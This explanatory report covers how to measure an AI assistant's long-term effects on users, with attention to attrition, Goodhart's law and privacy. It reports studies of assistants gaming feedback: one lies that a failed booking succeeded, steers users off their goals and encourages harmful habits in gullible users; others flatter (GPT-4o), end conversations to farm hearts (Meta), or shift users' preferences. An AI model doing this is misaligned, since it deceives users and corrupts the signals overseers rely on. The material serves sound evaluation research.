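The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so the early effect exaggerated the average over nine years. With 18 months of data the index came close to the actual effect, but with three months it would have missed most of the benefit. The surrogates, which were early employment, earnings and welfare payments, were also closely related to the outcome. The equivalent for Ana would be an early score on a solo query test, rather than her satisfaction.

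Much of the forecast's precision came from its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The comparability condition also failed a statistical test at 18 months, though the forecast was still accurate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports success in forecasting revenue. After the first month, forecasts from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months.

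*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts on experimentation from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that effects rarely change direction between a short experiment and a long one. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, the early effect on the outcome they care about.

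Their experience supports short trials of things like notifications and rankings, where the outcome is usually how much people use the product or how much money it makes. None of the experiments Sigerson and colleagues list measured what users could do unaided. The cases they describe where short-term effects failed to predict long-term ones are the cases most like an assistant. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

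An assistant that gives half an answer could get more messages in its first week than one that gives full answers, but fewer in its sixth month. Two weeks of usage data would then make the worse assistant look better.

### Effects that build up

Some effects take a long time to appear because people have to learn something first. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied one example. People who see many poor ads gradually stop looking at them, which the researchers call ads blindness, and people who see better ones learn to pay attention. To isolate the learning, the researchers can show two groups different ads for several weeks, then show both groups the same ones. If the groups still click at different rates, the difference must come from what they learned. This research led Google to halve the advertising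 on mobile devices, because showing fewer ads earned more in the long run, according to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022).

The same logic applies to testing both groups without the assistant. They face the same conditions on the day of the test, so a difference between them reflects what they gained or lost beforehand.

Google's researchers found that the effect of changing the amount of advertising grew quickly at first and then leveled off, close to an exponential curve. If L is the eventual effect and h is the half-life, the time it takes to get halfway there, then the effect after time t is

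effect(t) = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Sigerson and colleagues' experts estimated that changes in social media rankings take around a month to reach half of their eventual effect on daily active users. With that half-life, a one-week experiment would capture only about 15% of the eventual effect.

A developer who fits such a curve to early results and extends it could mispredict later effects, because very different curves can start out alike. For example, one version of an assistant might eventually lower unassisted scores by 0.10 SD with a half-life of one month, and another by 0.25 SD with a half-life of three months.

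| Time since start | Faster, smaller loss | Slower, larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −0.05 SD | −0.05 SD |
| 8 weeks | −0.07 SD | −0.09 SD |
| 26 weeks | −0.10 SD | −0.19 SD |

At four weeks the two are practically identical. By the same formula used for other small differences, telling them apart would take about 70,000 people per arm at eight weeks but about 2,000 at 26 weeks, so waiting longer is more practical than adding users.

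Some effects may not appear while a trial is running. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, feelings of competence rose only after the two weeks without AI ended.

### What follow-up studies of AI users have found

The month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* shows that first impressions can mislead. Its 2,028 British participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the reserved ones more so. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about two more weeks, but the trial was too short to test this.

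Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, and this sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, they felt less and less understood. A developer that tested the friendly chatbot for only a day would have overestimated its appeal and underestimated users' attachment to it.

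Mood would also have been a poor surrogate. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved it at first, but after four weeks the difference in emotional health between their users and users of the reserved chatbots was zero, with a plausible range of −0.05 to +0.05 SD. This is strong evidence against a benefit larger than 0.05 SD at four weeks. It doesn't rule out a later harm, since people who grow attached to a chatbot may start to see less of their friends.

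In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice in five daily sessions. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their survey answers, and a third's had no information about them. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day. But it shows that the increases didn't depend on personalization. Researchers who tested only a personalized assistant, before and after use, would probably have attributed them to it.

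After the first session, people with the personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. For the chatbot that used the survey, about half of that gap had closed by the fifth day. A one-day test would have missed this change and suggested only that personalization makes people less inclined to follow advice.

Studies that last a year are rarer and harder to interpret. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up 114 of the 149 participants in a five-week experiment from 2024. Some had been assigned to talk to an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. They became more attached to it, but neither they nor the comparison group reported becoming more dependent over the five weeks. A year later, problematic use (use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives) was higher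 among those who had earlier reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did.

Suh and colleagues suggest watching people's motives for early warning signs. But they measured problematic use only at the end of their study, so some people may have had the problem all along. Their questionnaire for problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. This is close to what they mean by emotional use, so it probably inflates the link between emotional and problematic use. For skills, they cite Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of cancer specialists, in which immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment, the pattern a two-week trial would be most likely to miss.

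*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these year-long studies. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still heavily engaged a year later reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person. The associations are small. Using the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than average at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

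Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so their data can't show which came first. They also reran the analysis with simulated figures for chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The closer those figures came to the use people had reported a year earlier, the weaker the link with later wellbeing became. This may be because the effects of chatbot use fade within months, or because people who are unhappy at a given time use chatbots more at that time.

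Zhang and colleagues also cite a 12-month study by Folk and Dunn that examined both whether turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. If both are true, each would increase the other, and a short study could badly underestimate the total effect. But even a year of repeated surveys can't exclude an outside cause, such as a divorce that first makes someone lonely and later leads them to fill empty evenings by talking to AI.

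### What goes wrong in a long study

Attrition is the obvious problem with longer studies. Anthropic's six-month survey lost 72% of its participants, and the Character.AI study lost 63% over a year. Most of the people who left the Character.AI study could no longer be reached. Zhang and colleagues had recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and about 60% of the original participants were no longer active there. About 92% of the roughly 478 people they could still reach came back. A developer that recruits through its own product may reach more of its participants, but it will lose touch with people who stop using the product.

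Attrition distorts results most when the people who leave a study differ from those who stay. In the Character.AI study, people who returned for the second survey had started with lower wellbeing and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned, so some of the drop comes from the lower starting wellbeing of those who returned.

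Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to account for people who dropped out before the second survey. They first modeled each person's chance of returning, using answers from the first survey, such as wellbeing, chatbot use and age, and the number of tasks the person had completed on Prolific. They then used that model to adjust the analysis for the kinds of people who tend to leave. The number of tasks is useful because it strongly predicts who returns but should have little to do with later wellbeing. The correction still depends on the model being right, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it can't remove bias from causes they didn't measure, such as a breakdown in the month before the second survey.

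An analyst who doesn't trust such a model can calculate bounds on the effect instead. Suppose 1,000 people have an assistant and 1,000 don't, and 800 from each group take a solo test six months later. If 60% of the first group's test-takers pass and 65% of the second's do, the apparent effect is −5 percentage points. In the worst case for the assistant, everyone missing from its group would have failed and everyone missing from the other group would have passed, so the effect would be −24 points. In the best case, the reverse is true and the effect is +16 points. If 950 people from each group had taken the test, with the same pass rates, the range would have been about −10 to 0.

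Narrower bounds require assuming that having the assistant never makes anyone more likely to return. Suppose 900 people return from the group without the assistant but only 800 from the group with it. Under that assumption, the larger group contains 100 extra people whose counterparts in the other group left. The analyst calculates the effect twice, once without the larger group's 100 highest scores and once without its 100 lowest. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal shifts that group's average by about 0.21 SD, so an apparent effect of −0.10 SD could be anything from −0.31 to +0.11. Reminders and bonuses are usually a better use of money than a larger sample that half the participants will leave. The month-long chatbot trial paid people for their time, with bonuses for finishing each week, and 91% of those who started finished.

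The assistant also changes during the study. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find out what Character.AI had changed between their two surveys. In a six-month trial with monthly updates, the treatment is a sequence of versions, and the outcome is Y(z₁, z₂, …, z₆), where each z is the version a person had that month. A school deciding whether to subscribe can learn what it needs by comparing people who had the whole sequence with people who had no assistant, since its students would get the updates too. The developer can learn much less from that comparison about which update caused any harm. Keeping some participants on one version would help, but they would have to use an aging product, and the developer would have to keep fixing its safety problems.

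People's goals also change. If Ana moves into management in April, a lower query score in June may not matter to her. Researchers can keep her in the analysis and ask at each survey which skills she still needs, so that readers can see the results for people whose jobs stayed the same. Dropping everyone who changed jobs would be a mistake, because the assistant may have helped some of them get promoted.

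Life events such as illness or a first child add noise even to a randomized trial. They are a bigger problem in studies without random assignment, where a new job can change both someone's use of AI and their confidence.

Staggered entry helps separate the effects of long use from the effects of particular dates. A developer could randomly assign new users to get a feature in January, March or May, and test all three groups every month. If a faulty model update in June lowers scores, it will lower them in all three groups at the same time. If four months of use erodes a skill, the January group's scores will fall in May and the March group's in July. The developer can also use a late group to measure how the current version affects beginners, because people who have used the assistant since January are no longer beginners.

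### Releasing now and checking later

A developer can release the new version based on a two-week forecast and keep a permanent holdout group, whom the assistant still asks to try a query first. After six months, the developer can compare the forecast with the measured effect. If the forecast was +0.08 SD and the effect is −0.07 SD, it can restore the old behavior, and it knows that satisfaction is a misleading predictor for this kind of change.

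Such a holdout can be a tiny share of users. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,280 people per arm, so if only 28% agree to take the test, the developer must invite about 22,400 per arm. For a company with 100 million users, that is about one user in 4,500. Companies already keep holdouts for commercial reasons. Facebook has long withheld advertising from a random group of users, and Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* treats this as a nine-year experiment. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more.

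During a long experiment, however, engineers have to maintain the old behavior while everything around it changes, and some people go without an improvement for months. Sigerson and colleagues' experts still thought at least some long experiments were worth running, because nothing else can validate a surrogate index.

Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of surrogate indices that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. For assistants, each entry would have to cover one kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index based on experiments with notifications could be badly wrong about rankings, and one based on changes of tone would probably be no better at predicting the effect of giving full answers instead of hints. An index estimated from trials alone also needs at least as many long trials as it has surrogates, so an index with only satisfaction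 and practice as surrogates would need at least two, and realistically many more. Companies tend to stop experiments that start badly, which protects users but would leave the library with the least evidence about the most harmful changes.

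## What happens when developers optimize for the measure

A developer with a good measure of its users' long-term skills could use it to check each new version of its assistant, or it could train the assistant to raise the measure. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues, a team led from Google, proposed that developers train on long-term measures by turning them into rewards, which are scores that training pushes up, or constraints, which are limits that training must stay within.

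Some researchers argue that current training rewards the replies people prefer at the time and ignores what happens to those people later. Under their proposal, signs of skill loss in users' messages would count against the assistant during training. A developer could also change the assistant's instructions in real time if someone's conversations crossed a danger threshold. They end by calling for evaluation targets "that can be optimized against".

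Testing users' skills may change little by itself. If the developer of Ana's assistant runs those tests once a year but trains the assistant on users' thumbs-ups every week, the thumbs-ups will shape how it behaves.

The opposing view is that a measure stays informative only while nobody trains on it. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate versions of an assistant would leave users more skilled, and a test of the assistant's conversations passes 80% of those 20 and 20% of the other 80. Then 16 good versions and 16 bad ones pass, so a version that passes has a 50% chance of being good. A developer who uses the test only to select versions has to build about three for each one that passes. If the developer instead trains every version until it passes, and the bad ones learn to pass without teaching any better, all 100 pass and the chance falls back to 20%.

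But training on the test might make some versions better. If it turned half of the 80 bad versions into good ones, 60 of the 100 would be good, and the developer would do better than by keeping the test for checking. So the dispute is mainly about whether the easiest way to raise a score is to help the user, which a developer can't check with its only test after training on it.

### Selecting for noise

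The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law, though *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the law into several mechanisms. The simplest occurs whenever a developer picks the version with the best score, even if no training is involved.

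Suppose a developer surveys the users of 100 versions and releases the one with the highest average score. Across versions, the survey score has a correlation of 0.3 with tested unassisted capability, and both follow bell curves. (An SD here is the typical spread among versions, not among people.) The best of 100 will typically be about 2.5 SD above average on the survey. Its expected capability is

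0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 SD

The rest of the winner's lead on the survey comes from things that raise the score without making users more capable, such as a pleasant tone or luck in who answered. The winner is probably still better than average, but there is about a one-in-five chance that it is worse.

| Versions compared | Winner's survey score | Winner's expected capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.5 SD | +0.46 SD |
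| 100 | +2.5 SD | +0.75 SD |
| 1,000 | +3.2 SD | +0.97 SD |

The more versions of an assistant a developer compares by survey score, the more the top score overstates how much that version improves its users' abilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because someone who knows how closely the scores correlate with users' abilities can discount the top score accordingly. But the developer can know this only after testing the users of many earlier versions.

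Discounting also fails if a few versions have very large errors. Suppose one version in 100 flatters people and so gains 5 SD on the survey while lowering their capability by 1 SD. A developer that compares ten versions probably won't include such a version, and its winner's expected capability is about +0.3 SD. A developer that compares 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, which will almost certainly win, so its winner's expected capability drops to about −0.3 SD. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that when errors follow a bell curve, a very high score is only less useful than it looks, but when extreme errors are common enough, the highest scorers can be worse than versions with slightly lower scores.

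### Breaking the link between the measure and the goal

A measure can also predict an outcome well until developers optimize for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a program trained to predict quality may score longer answers higher, and training an assistant on those scores will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

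Analysts who try a query before asking for help may learn more, so a developer might also train its assistant to raise the number of attempts. The assistant could do this by refusing to answer until the user has typed something. Ana, an analyst with a deadline, types three words and presses enter. This counts as an attempt even though she learns nothing from it, so the count no longer distinguishes her from someone who spent ten minutes on the problem.

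This is a particular risk for Mitchell and colleagues' proposal because skills tests produce little data. A developer that tests 10,000 people twice a year gets 20,000 scores, and each reflects months of conversations. Training on those scores alone would be slow, so the developer would probably have to train on a program's estimate of each user's skill, based on what the user types. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can be weak, and that a person who shows no sign of a problem in conversation may still have it. The assistant also influences what people type, and it might be much easier to get Ana to write like someone who understands queries than to teach her to write queries.

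### Changing the user

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the preferences of the person who rates it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze systems that can do this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, which earns the system −100 points, but it makes him a believer, so each later one earns +100. If the system maximizes his ratings as he gives them, converting him leaves it with a net gain from the third round onward.

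Training an assistant on outcomes over months can reward it for changing its users even if this lowers its scores at first, because later scores have time to make up the loss. But training on short-term ratings isn't safe either, because it can reward clickbait, which gets attention immediately but loses trust later. A system trained over a longer period has a reason to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

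Suppose the developer asks Ana in December how satisfied she is with her abilities. The assistant could raise her reported satisfaction by teaching her to write queries or by gradually convincing her that nobody needs to. The second might be easier, and she would answer sincerely either way. Measuring whether people get what they ask for has the same weakness because, as Li and colleagues point out, a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

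It is hard to say which of a person's preferences should count instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules. Judging by a person's original preferences can lock them into views they would have outgrown, while judging by their final preferences lets the system persuade them without limit. Every rule either permits some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system can barely act. Forbidding all influence makes little sense for a tutor, whose job is to change the student.

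### How an assistant could game each measure

None of these tactics requires an assistant to intend anything. Training makes whatever raised the score more common.

| Measure | How the score could rise without users becoming more capable |
|---|---|
| Return visits | The assistant leaves work half finished, or users lose the skill to manage without it |
| Satisfaction surveys | The assistant flatters users shortly before the survey |
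| Tests without the assistant | The assistant drills users on the kinds of question in the test |
| Whether users reach their goals | The assistant steers users toward easier goals |
| Average skill of current users | Users who are doing badly leave |

One of OpenAI's learning graders scores whether a student achieved her goal. Such a grader would reward an assistant for suggesting a smaller goal.

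Losing less skilled users raises the average score, and this tactic is the easiest to overlook because each conversation may look fine. If the least skilled 10% of users leave because the assistant's replies to beginners have become impatient, the average skill of those who remain rises by about 0.2 SD, though nobody has learned anything. That increase is as large as many real effects in this field. Comparing all users by their original group assignment avoids the error, but only if the developer can persuade those who left to take the test.

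### Facebook's change of target

Facebook has tried to replace an engagement metric with something closer to wellbeing. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank News Feed posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site and gave their wellbeing as a reason (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'*, 2018). In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the aim as helping people connect more with each other and spend less time consuming media alone.

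Facebook used a points system to measure how meaningful interactions were. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends or strangers. But people also write long comments when they are furious, so a high score could reflect anger instead of meaning.

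Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and people found posts from close connections more meaningful. The number of daily users mostly increased in the company's tests. But publishers and political parties learned which posts drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. In repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

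In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of sharing. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other posts if it noticeably reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political content. A spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The documents are better evidence that parties and publishers changed what they posted than that users became angrier people.

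Facebook's surveys, which were separate from the point system, showed the problem within months. The company was slow to act on them, partly because the new measure also helped its business. Comments and original posts had been declining since before the change, and the point system helped slow the decline in comments.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong partly because the company used the same kind of feedback to train the model and to check it. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The company's trial with users before release also counted thumbs-ups, so a model trained to earn them was likely to do well in it, however else the model had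 changed.

OpenAI overrode its own staff's doubts about the update, and its release process had no specific test for flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then started adding tests for flattery to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when tests with users look good.

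OpenAI also changed what it wanted to optimize. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. Optimizing for long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would not have helped Ana, who was satisfied with her assistant for almost six months while her skill declined. Anthropic also found that users gave some disempowering conversations above-average ratings, which is another reason to doubt that satisfaction is a safe target.

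### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a similar experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so about once in 1,000 replies. The researchers trained a program on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

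The researchers then trained three new versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned each user to one of the three.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

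People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. That version received only about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But that correlation came from ordinary conversations, and a goodbye that earns a heart doesn't give users a new reason to return. A developer that trains on a surrogate for long-term skill could likewise raise the surrogate without improving skill, even if the surrogate predicted skill well before training.

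### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant mostly stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A measure of how many users reached their goals could easily count a user who had given up on the trip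 as a success.

In another task, users discussed harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of them rated the assistant well for encouraging the habit, and the researchers had written these users as gullible or overdependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the other 98% proper advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the assistant's results on such tests but left it nearly as harmful to the vulnerable users as before, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

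The researchers designed these users to reward bad behavior, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward it. Llama-3-8B is also far weaker than current assistants, though larger models from another family behaved similarly. The study is good evidence that if a small minority of users have a weakness, training can find and exploit it. For a long-term measure, the weakness might be that some people are easily persuaded they have learned something.

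### Which defenses work

The simplest defense is to keep one measure out of training. A developer could train its assistant on ratings and conversation scores, and use tests without the assistant only to decide whether to release it. This settles much of the dispute between training and auditing, because a developer can do both with different measures. Facebook used its surveys to help make release decisions, and Huang and colleagues keep part of their benchmark private to keep it out of training. But a reserved measure becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to choose between versions. Picking the best of 100 versions on the reserved test would again select for noise, so the developer should use it only to accept or reject a few finalists. The developer can also test the winner again on new users. If luck produced the first score, the second will be lower. Retesting with a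 satisfaction survey wouldn't catch an assistant that flatters users, though, because it would do well both times.

Changing the questions each time would stop an assistant from teaching the answers. Exam boards do this routinely, but nobody seems to have published a study of it with an assistant trained on the test results. The assistant could still drill people on the format of the test, and a narrow test would be a poor target even if its questions stayed secret. Drilling matters less if the test covers most of what the job requires, because coaching a user for a broad test of query writing is much the same as teaching them to write queries.

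Combining measures helps if they fail in different ways. If a developer averages two measures that each correlate 0.3 with capability, and their errors are unrelated, the average correlates 0.41 with capability. The expected capability of the top-scoring version out of 100 then rises from 0.75 to about 1.0 SD. If both measures reward flattery and correlate 0.7 with each other, it rises to only about 0.82 SD. A satisfaction survey is therefore better combined with a solo test than with a thumbs-up count.

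Han and colleagues at Meta trained on helpfulness and safety as well as hearts, which limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Even the version that gave hearts less weight used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, though without the obvious repetition. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, but they left this for future work. Their suggestion is close to the constraints in Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. Constraints are the safer half of that proposal, because an assistant that must not lower users' test scores gets no reward for raising them. It could still learn to meet the constraint by coaching users for the test.

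Hiding the measurement from the assistant would also help. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses as it can with its own users. A developer could get some of this protection by sending surveys at random times, days after a conversation, and keeping the answers out of the assistant's memory. This would prevent the assistant from timing its flattery to the surveys, though it could still flatter users all the time.

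Outside evaluators have less reason to explain away a bad result. Facebook's staff knew about the problem with its ranking for years before the Journal reported it. The outside researchers working on OpenAI's study in Estonia are also helping the company develop the measures. Independence won't help if evaluators rely on a test the company has already trained on. They may also need more than standard tests, which missed most of the harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Checking conversations like the ones used in training worked better when the harm was obvious, but usually only the developer has such conversations.

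Penalizing an assistant for influencing users' answers is the least developed defense. One of Carroll and colleagues' rules requires people's preferences to change exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their small worked examples, the only policy this rule allowed was to do nothing. Applying it also requires knowing how people would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe for any one person.

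A randomized holdout can show how an assistant changes what its users value on average. Suppose a developer asks people with and without the assistant how important it is to be able to write queries alone. Both groups average 4 out of 5 in June, but by December the holdout group still averages 4 and the assistant's users average 3. The assistant has probably changed what its users value, so a rise in their satisfaction over the same months deserves less trust. Training the assistant to close that gap would be a mistake, because some users may have changed their minds for good reasons. Using the comparison to check the survey would require one extra question.

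## Privacy, consent and control of the data

Asking users even one extra question about what they value adds to the privacy risk, because the developer would store Ana's answer with her test scores, mood ratings and conversations. Within a year, it would know things about her that her manager, doctor and sister don't. Mitchell and colleagues, who want more long-term studies, accept that such studies raise concerns about privacy and surveillance. The case for going ahead anyway is that developers already have the conversations, and that they are changing how hundreds of millions of people work without knowing the effects on them.

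### What the record would reveal

Suppose Ana's file shows a query score of 50 in January and 40 in June, low mood on most Sunday evenings, and a conversation in March about panic attacks. A stranger would learn little from any one of these records, but listed by date under her name, they look like the start of an illness. An insurer selling income protection would like to know that before setting her premium, as would an employer before deciding whom to promote. Both could easily misjudge her, because a short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's ability, and Ana's score fell because she had stopped practicing.

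The developer could misuse the file even if it never leaked. As Ana's skill declined, the amount she would have to be paid to give up her assistant for a month rose from $50 to $300. A developer that knew whose skills had declined would therefore know which users it could charge more.

Researchers learn most by linking different kinds of data, so they can't solve the privacy problem by keeping them apart. Anthropic linked survey answers to usage logs in its wellbeing study. The terms for its AI interviewer also allow the company to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and to analyze a person's answers from several studies together. Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because a colleague who knows that Ana started in January, works with an unusual database and was off sick in the first week of May could probably pick her out.

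### What each protection costs

A developer can have a program read the conversations and release only totals, such as the share of users who asked for an explanation. Nobody reads Ana's messages, and the program drops any group so small that its members might be recognizable. Dropping small groups also hides rare problems. The severe reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in 1 in 1,300 conversations would turn up about 190 times in a sample of 250,000. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic's goal for its analysis tool was a minimum of 1,000 users per group, and a rule like that could remove all 190. Totals also can't show whether the people who asked for explanations in January had stopped by June.

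With on-device scoring, Ana's laptop marks her query and sends only the mark. Researchers can't reread her query if they later find a fault in the marking. A program small enough to run on a laptop may also mark less accurately than an expert. If its marks correlate at 0.8 with the expert's and its errors are random, a trial needs about 1.6 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.8²) to detect the same effect as one that uses the expert's marks.

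Keeping conversations only briefly limits what a thief can steal or a court can order the developer to hand over. But a developer that deletes January's conversations in February can't rescore them in June with a better classifier. If it also deletes January's scores, it loses the baseline, and a trial may need about twice as many people. A developer can keep the baseline and most of the privacy benefit by deleting the conversations and storing each score under a random code.

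Users can also download their own histories and donate them to researchers. Donated histories can cover every assistant a person uses, which one company's logs can't, but they come only from people willing to share. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, only about half of the participants shared their usage records. If the half who donated had lost an average of 4 points of skill and the other half had lost 12, a study of donors would report a loss of 4 points when the true average was 8. Recruiting more donors of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently.

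### Adding noise to each answer

Local differential privacy protects people even from the researchers, because each person's device scrambles the answer before sending it. Suppose the question is whether Ana could do her job for a week without the assistant. Her phone reports her true answer with probability p and the opposite answer the rest of the time, where

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The privacy parameter ε sets the amount of noise, and a lower ε means more noise. When ε is 1, p is 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 0.73. Anyone who sees Ana's report can then change their odds on her true answer by a factor of at most e^ε, or 2.7. An employer who thought there was a 10% chance that she couldn't cope should raise that to 23% after seeing a "no".

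Researchers can still recover the average. If a share π of people would truthfully answer "no", the share of reports that are "no" will be about

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)π = 0.27 + 0.46π

They subtract 0.27 from the reported share and divide by 0.46. The division corrects the estimate but also magnifies its chance error. Near an even split, the study needs

1 / (2p − 1)² = 1 / 0.462² ≈ 4.7

times as many people to be as precise as one that collects true answers. Rare answers cost much more, because false reports swamp the true ones.

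| Privacy parameter | Chance of a truthful report | Extra people needed, true share near 50% | Extra people needed, true share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 17 times as many | 83 times as many |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.7 times as many | 20 times as many |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.7 times as many | 4.8 times as many |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.2 times as many | 2.2 times as many |

At a privacy parameter of 1, a trial would need about 7,200 people per arm, instead of about 1,500, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between pass rates of 60% and 65%. A large developer could run a trial that size, but a university probably couldn't.

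Scrambling protects Ana less in a study that lasts for months, because each new report reveals more about her. If she answers the same question every month and six reports all come back "no", each one multiplies the odds that her true answer is "no" by 2.7. Together they multiply the odds by about 400, which makes an observer almost certain of her answer. To keep the total privacy parameter at 1, each report would need a parameter of one-sixth, and each month's estimate would then need about 145 times as many people as it would with unscrambled answers. Her phone could instead reuse its first scrambled answer, but only while her true answer stays the same, and the study is meant to measure whether that answer changes.

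Noise distorts the result much less if a trustworthy party collects the true answers and adds noise only to the published total, rather than to each person's answer. With 1,000 people and a privacy parameter of 1, the noise typically moves the result by 0.14 percentage points, while ordinary sampling error is about 1.6 points. However, participants then have to trust whoever holds their answers.

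### What European law covers

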